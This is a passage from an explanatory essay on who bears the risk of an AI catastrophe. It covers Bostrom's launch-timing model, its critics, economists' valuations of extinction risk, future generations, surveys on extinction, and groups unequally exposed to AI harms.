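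The length of the wait depends on what makes a person badly off. Counting having few years left as a misfortune gives old people extra weight and shortens the wait, while counting having lived only a few years gives young people extra weight and lengthens it. Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they receive a drug that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. The 10-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim to it just for having lived fewer years.

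Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare whole lifespans. In rich countries, this gives the most weight to people around 80, who have missed the medical progress that today's children can expect, so it again favours an earlier launch. The effect in poor countries is less clear because many children there die very young.

Some people think that a life is complete after about 70 years and that further years add little, which would make it best to wait significantly longer before launching advanced AI. On that view, old people have hardly anything to gain from rejuvenation, while a failed launch would deprive young people of the years they need to complete their lives. Bostrom replies that extra years look unattractive now because old age so often brings illness, pain and loneliness, which the new medicine is supposed to remove. Many old people value extra time even now. When researchers asked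 hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of their next year they would trade for excellent health, over two in three would part with a month or less.

The argument that poor people should accept more risk also assumes that they would receive the treatment. Bostrom sets aside how AI's benefits would be distributed between countries, but this could change the result. Suppose superintelligence arrives safely and each person has only a 5% chance of getting the new medicine, while everyone else lives the usual 40 years. The highest risk worth accepting then falls from 97% to 63%. With a 1% chance of treatment, it falls to about 25%. People with the least access to medicine today may therefore have much less reason to accept the risk than their short life expectancy suggests.

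### What a count of life-years leaves out

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accepts that a safe superintelligence could greatly extend life, but objects that the paper he is criticizing counts almost nothing as in people's interests except the length and quality of their own lives, when most people want other things too. He suspects that an average person, asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would think the question was mad rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%.

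A defender of the calculation could reply that people are confused about what is good for them. Häggström calls this paternalism and rejects it when the promised benefit comes with a 95% chance that everyone dies. He also objects that the paper never mentions consent.

Bostrom considers people's concern for their families. An old person might prefer a later launch for the sake of a grandchild, while a young person might prefer an earlier one for the sake of a grandparent, and Bostrom expects these preferences to roughly cancel out. This argument covers only relatives who are already alive, not a couple's hopes for the children they plan to have or anyone's wish that the world go on after them.

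Some evidence suggests that people do have such wishes, though their answers vary with the question. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites a survey in which 23% of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they also asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

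Even a modest concern for humanity's survival can greatly change the best launch date. In the example with a 50% initial risk and 5% annual progress, purely self-interested people would launch after 9 years, at a 32% risk. People willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely could wait almost 22 years, launch at a risk of about 16%, and still expect to live for nearly 700 years.

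Bostrom has replied to such criticism that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but that it may form part of a more plausible view and is worth examining separately. He adds that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in distant centuries, so their behaviour is closer to this stance than to complete impartiality between present and future people. That may be true, but someone who cares less about future generations than about present ones can still care a great deal whether future generations exist. Häggström thinks this separate analysis lets Bostrom disown the reckless conclusions that readers may draw from it. Bostrom does warn in the paper that its models do not support any particular policy, and that a badly designed pause could push AI development into secret or military programmes.

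Another problem is how the model combines the prospects of many people. According to a footnote in the paper, the probability of catastrophe could also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. A 97% chance that everybody dies then has the same value as the certain death of 97% of people, chosen at random, with the remaining 3% living for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's survival has a reason to think the first is worse, because the survivors in the second could rebuild and have descendants.

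Bostrom answers that the 97% figure marks the point at which life expectancy stops rising, and that he never meant it as an acceptable level of risk. The later models account for more factors and often give lower figures, but in them a launch with a 32% risk of killing everyone still has the same value as one that is certain to kill about 2.6 billion people and spare the rest. Adding risk aversion about one's own lifespan doesn't change this, because each person faces the same odds either way.

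Bostrom has also argued that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the expected results are identical. This is a serious reply because many moral theories distinguish between killing people and exposing them to a risk, but it is less persuasive when the people exposed have no say. He adds that a lottery that only 3% of people survive would leave them with extremely unequal lives, even if they all started with the same chance. That is true, but it implies that universal death is in one respect better than the survival of a few. People who find one of these outcomes worse than the other need a measure that considers more than each individual's odds, such as one that also values humanity's survival or gives extra weight to many deaths at once.

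The model also allows only two outcomes after a launch. Either everyone dies, or life becomes longer and perhaps better. If people lived for centuries but permanently lost control to AI systems, that would count as a success unless the loss made their own lives worse. The same is true of a lasting dictatorship that kept its subjects healthy. If some outcomes are worse for people than death, the acceptable risk is lower than the formulas imply.

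### The price of a small risk of death

Economists have reached more cautious conclusions by considering the interests of people alive today. Their main tool is the *value of a statistical life*, the amount that people will together pay to prevent one expected death among them. If 10,000 people would pay an average of $1,000 each to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, they would pay $10 million in total to prevent one death on average. Researchers estimate the figure by asking people what they would pay, or by observing how much extra workers earn in dangerous jobs and how much buyers spend on products such as bicycle helmets. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million.

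In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) uses the value of a year of life to ask how much extinction risk people should accept in return for economic growth. In the simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year that people use it. People should keep using it as long as the extra growth is worth more than the extra risk. With these numbers, they should stop once a year of life has become worth ten times annual consumption, because 10% growth divided by a 1% risk is 10. A year of life for an average American is currently worth about six times annual consumption.

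How long they should use the AI depends on how much they still value extra consumption as they get richer. If each doubling of consumption increases well-being by the same amount, they should use it for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, and the chance of extinction would be about one in three. If extra consumption loses its value faster, as many economic models assume, they should stop after four and a half years, with a 57% gain in consumption and a 4% risk of extinction. If it loses its value faster still, the acceptable risk is 2%. If the annual risk of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, they should not use the AI at all.

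Even infinite wealth does little to change the cautious results, because those models limit how much well-being consumption can provide. But someone who is already rich may gain much more from another healthy decade than from another car, so Jones finds that large risks can be acceptable if AI also reduces mortality. The disagreement between Jones's cautious results and Bostrom's more risk-tolerant ones is therefore mainly about whether superintelligence would actually deliver rejuvenation. Jones and Bostrom also agree that poorer people should be the most willing to take risks. In Jones's model, they would be more willing to risk their lives for higher living standards because they gain more from each extra dollar.

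Shulman and Thornley put aside the benefits of AI and ask what the US government should spend to protect its citizens from catastrophe. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's estimates for the next 100 years, they combine a 10% risk from AI, a 3% risk from engineered pandemics and a 5% risk from nuclear war into a total of about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Since at least 5 billion out of fewer than 9 billion people would die, the average American has about a 1% chance of being killed in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. By the same method, the chance of being killed in a catastrophe caused by AI is roughly 0.6%.

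They then consider a package of precautions that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, including vaccines, protective equipment, monitoring for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. If the package lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it would save more than 180,000 American lives in expectation. Valuing each life at $7 million, the bottom of the official range, and discounting heavily because the benefit comes later, they estimate a total benefit of $646 billion. About $517 billion of that would go to Americans alive today, so the package would be worth its cost even if only the benefit to them were counted.

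Shulman and Thornley regard a reduction of 0.5 points as more realistic, and under less conservative assumptions the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. The 0.1-point figure is a judgement, which they defend as a low bar. Most of the package is for pandemics, and they expect AI safety and governance to need no more than about $10 billion of it. The calculation is therefore stronger evidence for spending to prevent catastrophes in general than for spending any particular sum on AI.

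Jones (2025) considers AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* According to Gilson (2026), Jones means both misuse and loss of control. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the average American produces in a year. In 2020 the United States gave up nearly 4% of its economic output in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

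The right amount to spend also depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's main example, the chance of extinction over the next decade is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, people should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, even if they give no weight to future generations. This would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

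Because the true values are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. In the other third it was almost always zero, because the risk was very small or spending could do little to reduce it. If the chance of extinction is 0.1% and the other assumptions in Jones's main example hold, the best level of spending is zero. Large spending is justified only if the risk is around half a percent or more and funding safety research reduces it.

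This advice is compatible with Bostrom's because it concerns how much to spend on safety, while his concerns when to launch. In the timing example with a 50% initial risk, suppose extra funding raised the rate of safety progress from 5% to 10% a year. The best delay would hardly change, but the risk at launch would fall from 32% to 19%, and average life expectancy would rise from 774 years to about 910. Even people who care only about their own lifespans would have a strong reason to pay for safety research.

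They may still be reluctant to pay if they doubt they will live to enjoy the benefits. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that extinction risk makes people more impatient. Parents who may die young still have reason to invest for their children, but not if the children would die too. A higher risk of extinction therefore weakens the incentive to invest in preventing it. In Jones's model, by contrast, a higher risk from AI usually justifies more spending, because the spending can remove part of that risk. The two results can both hold if people can reduce only some of the risk. The part they can reduce makes safety work more valuable, while the rest makes every long-term investment less valuable.

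Shulman and Thornley suggest that cost-benefit analysis also include citizens' *altruistic willingness to pay*, meaning what they would give to uphold their moral commitments. If each American would give $5 a year for humanity's long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges, where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild. Refuges would save few of the people now alive, so funding for them would depend on how much people today cared about the generations that might follow.

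## Future people

Future people can bear the risk of an AI catastrophe in two ways. If humanity survives, later generations may inherit a damaged world, or one run by AI systems that nobody can remove. If humanity dies out, those generations will never be born. It is easy to say who suffers in the first case but much harder to say who loses in the second, and most of the philosophical dispute is about the second.

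### Inheriting a damaged world

A decision that a company or government makes in 2030 can make someone born in 2150 suffer just as much as someone alive in 2030. Bostrom describes a scenario that he expects nearly everyone to find terrible, in which a small population scrapes a miserable living from a wrecked ecosystem while powerful technology goes unused.

Future generations can also have conflicting interests. Bostrom argues that a temporary fall in welfare might be worth accepting if humanity then used its resources slightly more efficiently in the long run, and he considers a delay of several million years brief on that scale. People living during the delay would be worse off, and only their distant descendants would benefit.

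A stranger difficulty is the *non-identity problem*, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Suppose a government can hand its courts and ministries to AI systems irreversibly within five years, or do so over fifty years and keep the power to reverse it. The fast route makes people richer for a few decades, but by 2150 citizens can no longer change any law that the systems have decided on. The choice also affects which jobs exist, where people live, whom they meet and when they have children. A child conceived a month later comes from a different egg and sperm, and so is a different person. After several generations, probably nobody alive on the fast route would have existed on the slow one.

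Ana is born in 2150 on the fast route. Her life is worth living, but it is worse than the lives other people would have had in 2150 on the slow route. She cannot complain that the government made her worse off, because she would never have been born on the slow route. On a strict person-affecting view, the fast route therefore harms nobody born in 2150 unless their life is not worth living.

Most people find this hard to believe. One response is to accept the impersonal view, on which the fast route is worse because people in 2150 have worse lives, whoever they are. Another is to say that the government wrongs Ana without making her worse off, because it brings her into a world that lacks political rights everyone should have. This response is weaker if Ana knows all the facts and is glad about the government's choice.

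The problem also takes time to appear. Anyone conceived before the decision is the same person whichever option is chosen, and many of today's children could still be alive in 2100. If an AI catastrophe comes within the next few decades, a large share of its victims will be people who are alive today.

### Peace, 99% and 100%

Parfit also wrote the best-known argument for counting people who might never be born. It compares three outcomes:

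1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population.
3. A nuclear war that kills 100%.

Everyone can agree that the second outcome is worse than the first and the third worse than the second, but Parfit asked which difference is greater. With today's population, going from peace to a war that kills 99% of people adds about 7.9 billion deaths, and going from 99% to 100% adds about 80 million. Parfit expected most people to choose the first difference, but he thought the second was very much greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years. If 1% of people survived, they could rebuild, and nearly all of human history might still lie ahead. The argument doesn't depend on the cause being nuclear war, so it applies equally to an AI catastrophe.

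Bostrom turned the idea into arithmetic in 2013. A billion people living on Earth at any one time, for a billion years, would have 10¹⁸ years of life between them. If each lives for a century, that makes 10¹⁶ lives, more than a million times the number of people alive now. Suppose some precaution lowers the probability of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, which is 0.00000001, or 10⁻⁸. Then

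10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

so the precaution saves 100 million lives in expectation. The same precaution saves only about 80 lives in expectation if we count nobody but the eight billion people alive today.

Bostrom considers 10¹⁶ a cautious figure because it leaves out settlement in space and minds that run on computers. Including computer minds raises his estimate to at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length.

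The calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. It also assumes that a life counts equally whenever someone lives it, and that it counts equally whether or not it has already begun. People who hold a person-affecting view reject that last assumption, and Bostrom himself sets it aside in his 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence.

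### Dying out, and nobody being left

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) distinguishes *Going Extinct*, the process by which the last people die, from *Being Extinct*, the condition afterwards, when nobody exists. The distinction resembles the one between dying and being dead, and a person can fear either without fearing the other.

On what Torres calls an *equivalence view*, extinction is bad only to the extent that Going Extinct involves suffering or cuts lives short. On a *further-loss view*, Being Extinct is bad as well. Torres compares these views using different ways in which a superintelligence might end humanity:

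| How humanity ends | Equivalence view | Further-loss view |
|---|---|---|
| The AI kills everyone with drones or pathogens | Terrible, because of the suffering and more than eight billion early deaths | Terrible for the same reasons, and also because nobody comes after |
| The AI kills everyone instantly and painlessly | Very bad if death harms the person who dies, which some philosophers deny | Very bad whether or not death harms the person who dies |
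| The AI persuades everyone, by good arguments, to stop having children, and humanity fades away over 120 years | Not bad | Still very bad |

The last case is far-fetched, but it harms nobody alive and so isolates the loss of future people. The philosopher Jan Narveson saw nothing bad in it. He argued that if people freely choose not to have children, nobody suffers or has their life cut short, so we have no duty to keep the species going. Finneron-Burns reached a similar conclusion from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, on the grounds that people who never exist cannot reject anything. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick disagreed, calling a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

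Narveson's position, that a person who is never born cannot lose anything, seems to have the awkward consequence that such a person cannot be spared anything either. Yet almost everyone thinks there is a strong reason not to conceive a child whose life would be nothing but agony. A defender of Narveson's position who accepts that reason has to explain why the prospect of a child's happy life is not a reason to conceive one. Sidgwick's position, that unlived happy lives are a loss, has the awkward consequence that couples who choose to have no children cause a small loss of the same kind.

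Torres holds an equivalence view with some qualifications and doubts that superintelligence will kill everyone, but still thinks there are very strong reasons to prevent extinction. Extinction would kill more people than any other catastrophe. It might also cause a kind of suffering that other disasters do not, because the last generation could not tell each other, as people in a war or an epidemic can, that it is not the end of the world. So even someone who gives no weight to unborn people may find the step from 99% of people dying to 100% somewhat worse than the extra deaths suggest.

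A further loss could fall on humanity as a whole rather than on future people, as in Frick's and Adams's arguments, or even on the dead. Torres cites the philosopher Günther Anders, who thought the dead would suffer a "second death" once nobody was left to remember them. Some philosophers think Being Extinct would be an improvement. David Benatar, the best known of them, argues that an empty world would contain no suffering and nobody to miss the pleasures it lacked. He would still condemn an AI that killed everyone, and accepts extinction only if people bring it about by choosing not to have children.

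### How many lives the future really holds

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) grants that unlived lives count but disputes Bostrom's numbers. To reach 10¹⁶ lives, humanity has to survive for a billion years, or ten million centuries. If every century carries the same risk of extinction, even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving that long requires the risk to stay below about two in a million per century. Many of the people who worry most about extinction put the risk this century between 15% and 20%. A seemingly tiny increase in the chance of surviving a billion years would therefore require an enormous reduction in risk in each century, including centuries that nobody alive today can influence.

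Other dangers also limit what any one precaution can achieve. A person whom AI safety research saves in 2060 may have descendants who die in a pandemic in 2160. Thorstad develops the point in *High risk, low reward*, using a simple model with a constant risk *r* in every century and a value *v* for each century that humanity survives. Lowering this century's risk by an absolute amount *f* is then worth

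f × v / r

With Bostrom's billion lives per century and his reduction of 10⁻⁸, the formula gives these results:

| Risk of extinction per century | Expected future lives | Expected lives saved by the same precaution |
|---|---|---|
| None after this century | 10 million billion | 100 million |
| 0.1% | 1,000 billion | 10,000 |
| 1% | 100 billion | 1,000 |
| 20% | 4 billion | 50 |

If a precaution removes a fixed number of percentage points of risk, it is worth less when risk is higher, because there is less future left to save. If it removes a fixed share of the risk, its value is the same at any level of risk. Halving a 20% risk removes ten percentage points, but from an expected future of only about five centuries, so the gain is half a century. Halving a 2% risk removes one point from an expected future of about fifty centuries, and the gain is again half a century. Even eliminating this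 century's risk adds only one century. Someone who thinks the present is very dangerous may still have excellent reasons to reduce the danger, but on this model most of those reasons concern people alive now or soon to be born.

Thorstad's other correction is that people may not have enough children to keep the population at ten billion, even if the Earth could perhaps support that many for a very long time. Women have on average about 1.1 children in South Korea, 1.7 in Brazil and 1.8 in the United States, and a population shrinks in the long run if the average stays below about two. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the world average settles at 1.66. In that case, no more than 20 to 30 billion people would be born in the future, even without a catastrophe. With 30 billion future lives, Bostrom's precaution saves 300 of them in expectation.

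That projection makes the bold assumption that current habits will continue for many centuries, and digital minds might multiply in ways that humans do not. But even 30 billion is almost four times the present population, so if unborn people count equally, they would still bear most of the loss from extinction this century. They would not, however, outnumber the living by a factor of a million, the ratio that makes every other concern look trivial in Bostrom's calculation.

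### Whether the danger passes

The bleakest rows of the table assume that the risk never falls. Many people who work on existential risk instead believe that it is high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries, which Thorstad calls the *time of perils* hypothesis. This greatly changes the results. Suppose the risk is 20% per century while the danger lasts, and a precaution cuts this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01%, the precaution is worth 160 centuries of human life. If the danger lasts twenty centuries and the risk then falls only to 0.1%, it is worth less than half a century.

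Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting such a drop in risk unconvincing. Carl Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad replies that modest gains in patience or international unity could not make the risk thousands of times smaller. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that richer societies would spend more on safety because they would have more to lose. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas AI and engineered pathogens become more dangerous as technology advances. Research meant to make people safer can also create new dangers.

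Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* sets aside the argument that matters most for AI, that a superintelligence could itself end the dangerous period by controlling every other threat. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, addresses this argument. People face the danger of nuclear war every year, but they may face the danger of superintelligence arriving only once. They might survive it and never face it again, or superintelligence might prove impossible. The reply puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%, which its author describes as a subjective judgement.

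The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar case in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. If there is a 10% chance that near-perfect safety is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity would otherwise last long enough to reach it, the value of preventing extinction falls by a factor of only 100, which hardly matters against a future of 10⁵² lives. But a commenter on the post noticed that the argument had changed. It began as the simple claim that dangerous technology threatens a huge future population. It now also requires that AI can become powerful enough to remove all other risks, and that people will then choose to multiply. The argument therefore won't persuade anyone who doubts that superintelligence is possible.

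Thorstad and the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell have debated each other on how much we can conclude from a small probability. Yetter-Chappell argues that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation. The table above supports this. If we are 99% confident that the risk will stay at 20% per century, and give a 1% chance to there being no risk after this century, Bostrom's precaution saves about a million lives in expectation instead of 50. The optimistic possibility accounts for most of the value unless its probability is below about one in two million.

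In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), Thorstad answers that nobody can simply assume the 1% without evidence. Anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes, such as one in which a dictator tortures everybody for a billion years, and these futures cannot all have a 1% chance. The time of perils hypothesis also combines several strong claims: that risk is very high today, that it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low without exception for perhaps a million years. Yetter-Chappell replied that the invented dystopias are much less credible than the time of perils, and that the 1% was only meant to illustrate how expected value works.

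Yetter-Chappell is right that showing a safe future is improbable does not show that it is unimportant. A probability below one in two million would also be a remarkably confident prediction about something nobody understands well. But the probability that a precaution works needs evidence too. Greaves and the philosopher Will MacAskill have suggested, as a lower bound, a 1-in-100,000 chance that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent an existential catastrophe from AI. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, that comes to $12,500 for each life saved. Thorstad cites an estimate of $5,000 for saving a life with bed nets against malaria. With 10¹⁶ future lives included, the AI spending costs one cent per life, so at that lower bound it is more cost-effective than bed nets only if future people are counted.

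### Discounting and influence

Discount rates also reduce the weight of future people. One reason for using them is impatience. At a rate of 1% a year, saving one person today would be worth more than saving 20,000 people a thousand years from now. Few philosophers think a person's date of birth can make that much difference to the value of saving them.

A better reason to discount future benefits is that there may be nobody left to receive them. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. *Extinction risk and longtermism* notes that, at this rate, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving ten thousand years.

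The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought Stern's figure for the annual risk of extinction was at least ten times too high. If the true rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01% a year, the chance of surviving ten thousand years is about 18%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the lower rate is correct. Discounting for extinction at a single fixed rate therefore gives much too little weight to the distant future whenever the rate is uncertain.

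Another objection, which philosophers call *cluelessness*, is that nobody can predict the distant effects of their actions. In Thorstad's example, a driver might run over the future founder of a world government, or the founder's chief opponent, and the government might have been bad. Preventing extinction seems to be an exception, because we can identify some of the dangers now and extinction is permanent without anyone maintaining it. By contrast, a law or institution protects later generations only while it lasts, and few have lasted even a thousand years.

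Thorstad doubts that this exception fully succeeds, because researchers who overlooked background risk and falling birth rates for years have probably overlooked other things that matter just as much. The case for preventing extinction for the sake of future people also requires that the future is likely to be good. Preventing extinction would not benefit them if most of them lived under a permanent AI-backed tyranny. Our influence on future people depends on whether anything we do now can last, and AI may make this more likely. An AI system that enforced the same rules for centuries would give the people who set those rules far more influence over later generations than any past legislator has had.

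### Whether people judge extinction uniquely bad

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about what most people think. The figures of 23%, 50% and 77% that Shulman and Thornley cite come from this survey. The researchers randomly divided 1,251 people in Britain into five groups and asked one group of 257 to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more believable. Most participants ranked the outcomes in that order, and the researchers then asked them whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. They counted people who chose the difference between the second and third as finding extinction uniquely bad.

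The other four groups each saw a changed version of the question. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third reminded participants to think about the long-term consequences, and a fourth told them that humanity, if it survived, would enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression. The same researchers repeated the study with 855 Americans and, using two of the versions, with 196 Oxford students. These are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad:

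| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Parfit had guessed correctly. Schubert and colleagues' explanation is that people think first of the victims and tend to overlook the long term. The sterility result supports this explanation in Britain, but in the United States the difference from the basic question was not statistically significant. The researchers also surveyed 71 people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause. Among those who ranked the outcomes as expected, 86% answered the basic question, which included no reminder, by judging extinction uniquely bad.

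The jump to 77% may have more than one cause, because the version with the very good future also specified that humanity would recover from the 80% catastrophe. The basic question did not specify this, and someone who expected the survivors never to rebuild could reasonably have thought that most of the loss had already happened. The answers are therefore weak evidence that people do not care about unborn generations.

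Other surveys suggest that people do care about future generations. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2021 survey of Americans in which 69% agreed that robots and AIs might harm future generations and 51% agreed that they might harm "me personally".

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed people in the United States and China, without repeating the three-outcome question. About two-thirds of participants or slightly more in each country said that extinction within a century would be bad. The loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations were among the reasons Americans endorsed most strongly. Yet when Americans ranked eight social problems, they placed extinction below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order.

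Coleman and colleagues then tried teaching the kind of reasoning behind Bostrom's calculation. They gave some of 568 Americans 10 to 15 minutes of training, with practice questions, in multiplying the probability of a disaster by its size. Most learned the method, but they gave extinction no higher priority than untrained participants did. The trained group's median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was also lower, at 5% compared with 12%.

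## Groups more exposed than others

A catastrophe from AI could harm some people far more than others, as do poverty, homelessness and poor healthcare, which Americans ranked above extinction. Some writers therefore object to calling humanity the risk bearer, because it makes a surgeon in Boston and a farmer in a district without a hospital sound equally at risk. They think protection should begin with the people AI would harm first and most.

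In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) accept that society should take existential risk seriously, but argue that it should take the harms AI already causes just as seriously. They also want AI's risks and benefits shared fairly, with special attention to groups that have long been disadvantaged.

Some critics distrust anyone who claims to speak for everybody. MacAskill asks readers to imagine living every human life, past and future, and then consider what they would want people to do today. Jecker and colleagues reply that the main supporters of this outlook are too alike to represent all humanity. Many belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible on the best available evidence. A 2022 magazine article described its typical member as a white man in his twenties with a degree, living in North America or Europe. Cremer and Kemp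 similarly worry about who gets to define a good future. This criticism gives a reason to ask what people with such similar lives might overlook, though it doesn't refute MacAskill's thought experiment, which anyone can try.

Jecker and colleagues point to ubuntu, an ethic from sub-Saharan Africa that is based on people's ties to each other and allows some partiality towards people alive today. Some African philosophers regard past, present and future generations as one community, so ubuntu doesn't require people to ignore the future.

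The case for starting with the most exposed groups is partly about saving lives and partly about fairness. Suppose a pathogen designed with AI reaches two countries of ten million people each. In the first, 30% of people catch it and 1% of those die, so it kills 30,000. In the second, which has fewer vaccines and hospital beds, 60% catch it and 3% of those die, so it kills 180,000. A treatment programme that halved the death rate among the infected would save 15,000 people in the first country and 90,000 in the second. If the programme cost the same in both, anyone who only wanted to save as many lives as possible would start with the second.

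Fairness affects the choice when helping the worse-off country would save fewer lives. If the same money could save 20,000 people in the first country or 15,000 in the second, spending it in the first would prevent more deaths. A prioritarian might still choose the second because its people are worse off.

### Weaker defences

The most familiar reason for unequal harm is that some people have less protection. Several experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues made this point in written comments. One expected communities that speak "low-resource" languages, which have little text for training AI, and countries with limited digital infrastructure to suffer disproportionately even if governments and companies took sensible precautions. Another expected AI agents to become so good at hacking that only organisations able to expand their defences at the same pace would have a chance of withstanding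 attacks.

People can also be exposed through an organisation that is trying to help them. In 2022 hackers broke into the records of the International Committee of the Red Cross and compromised the personal data of more than 515,000 people, including missing persons and people separated from their families by war or migration. The expert who gave this example did not attribute the attack to AI, but it shows that a cyberattack can badly expose people who can do almost nothing to prevent it.

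Medical software may add to the problem. Doctors often use a statistical formula to estimate kidney function, and some versions overestimate it in certain groups, which makes those patients less likely to receive a transplant. Jecker and colleagues also cite a preliminary study in which GPT-4, a language model from 2023, gave different diagnoses and treatment advice depending on a patient's race or gender.

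The overall harm from such tools is hard to judge. The expert who described the kidney formula asked what would happen without it. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that the same patients couldn't get, a biased estimate might still be better for them than none. In a pandemic, though, hospitals might rely on biased software to ration beds and drugs, with little time to check its advice.

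### Control and benefits held elsewhere

A country with good hospitals can still depend on AI systems it doesn't control. A foreign company that supplies the software for the country's banks and tax office can raise the price, change how the software works or withdraw it. One member of Saeri and colleagues' panel called the global south "incredibly vulnerable to the centralization of AI resources in the global north".

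Poorer countries have also had little say in the rules for AI. Jecker and colleagues cite a 2019 review of 84 documents on AI ethics, in which the United States and Britain accounted for more than a third of the principles and no African or South American country was represented. The review is old and the guidance it covers is not binding, but the same countries are often missing from the data used to build AI. The World Economic Forum reported in 2018 that an average American household could generate a data point every six seconds, while the average household in Mozambique, where about 90% of people had no internet access, generated none. A system trained without data about certain people is more likely to make mistakes about them, and they may have few local specialists to find and correct those mistakes.

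The same division exists inside rich countries. One of the panel's experts rated clerical and gig workers as highly vulnerable to rising inequality and worse jobs. The same expert rated cloud companies as barely vulnerable because demand for their services would grow.

People who are cut off from AI's benefits have less reason to accept its dangers. Those benefits could include Bostrom's life-extending medicine and new antibiotics. Researchers have already used AI to find two antibiotics, halicin and abaucin, and Jecker and colleagues warn that slowing AI down could delay benefits like these. People with poor healthcare might lose most from the delay, but only if the drugs would have reached them.

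### Deliberate targeting

In the cases so far, a group suffers because nobody has protected it, but a government or an armed movement may also set out to harm a particular group. One expert on the panel wrote that governments and organisations are already choosing to use AI to discriminate on a large scale. The examples included the Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim people in western China), Palestine, immigration enforcement and military decisions about whom to kill. The expert thought that ordinary precautions could stop intentional discrimination from spreading but would not bring the deaths below a hundred over five years. This is one anonymous person's judgement, and the published comment gives no calculation.

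Deliberate and accidental harm can be hard to distinguish. An agency that uses a face-recognition system despite knowing that it makes more mistakes about one ethnic group has chosen to put that group at greater risk, even if it does not want any particular innocent person arrested.

Weapons built for war between states can also appeal to people who want to destroy a particular group. In a study of nuclear weapons and racial violence, Meiches argues that these weapons gave rise to a white-supremacist fantasy of nuclear genocide. The study isn't about AI, but an AI system that helped people make weapons could attract the same kind of user.

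Backups and extra hospital beds do little for people whose own government is attacking them, because the government controls the hospitals. They may need protections that would be unusual in an ordinary disaster plan, such as encrypted messages, foreign asylum or limits on what the state can know about them.

### When a people's world ends

Writers concerned with genocide have objected sharply to Bostrom's classification of it as a "local" risk. His 2002 paper adds in brackets that several Indian nations were annihilated. His 2013 version of the classification counts harm to any "distinct group" as local, which would include even the murder of a people scattered across every continent.

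*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that this is callous and also mistaken on Bostrom's own terms. People who commit genocide try to eliminate some ways of being human for good and impose a new one. That looks like a permanent limit on what humanity can become, which is part of Bostrom's definition of an existential risk. He could answer that the loss of one people, however terrible, does not *drastically* reduce the potential of the whole species. But he would then have to explain how many peoples could disappear before the reduction became drastic.

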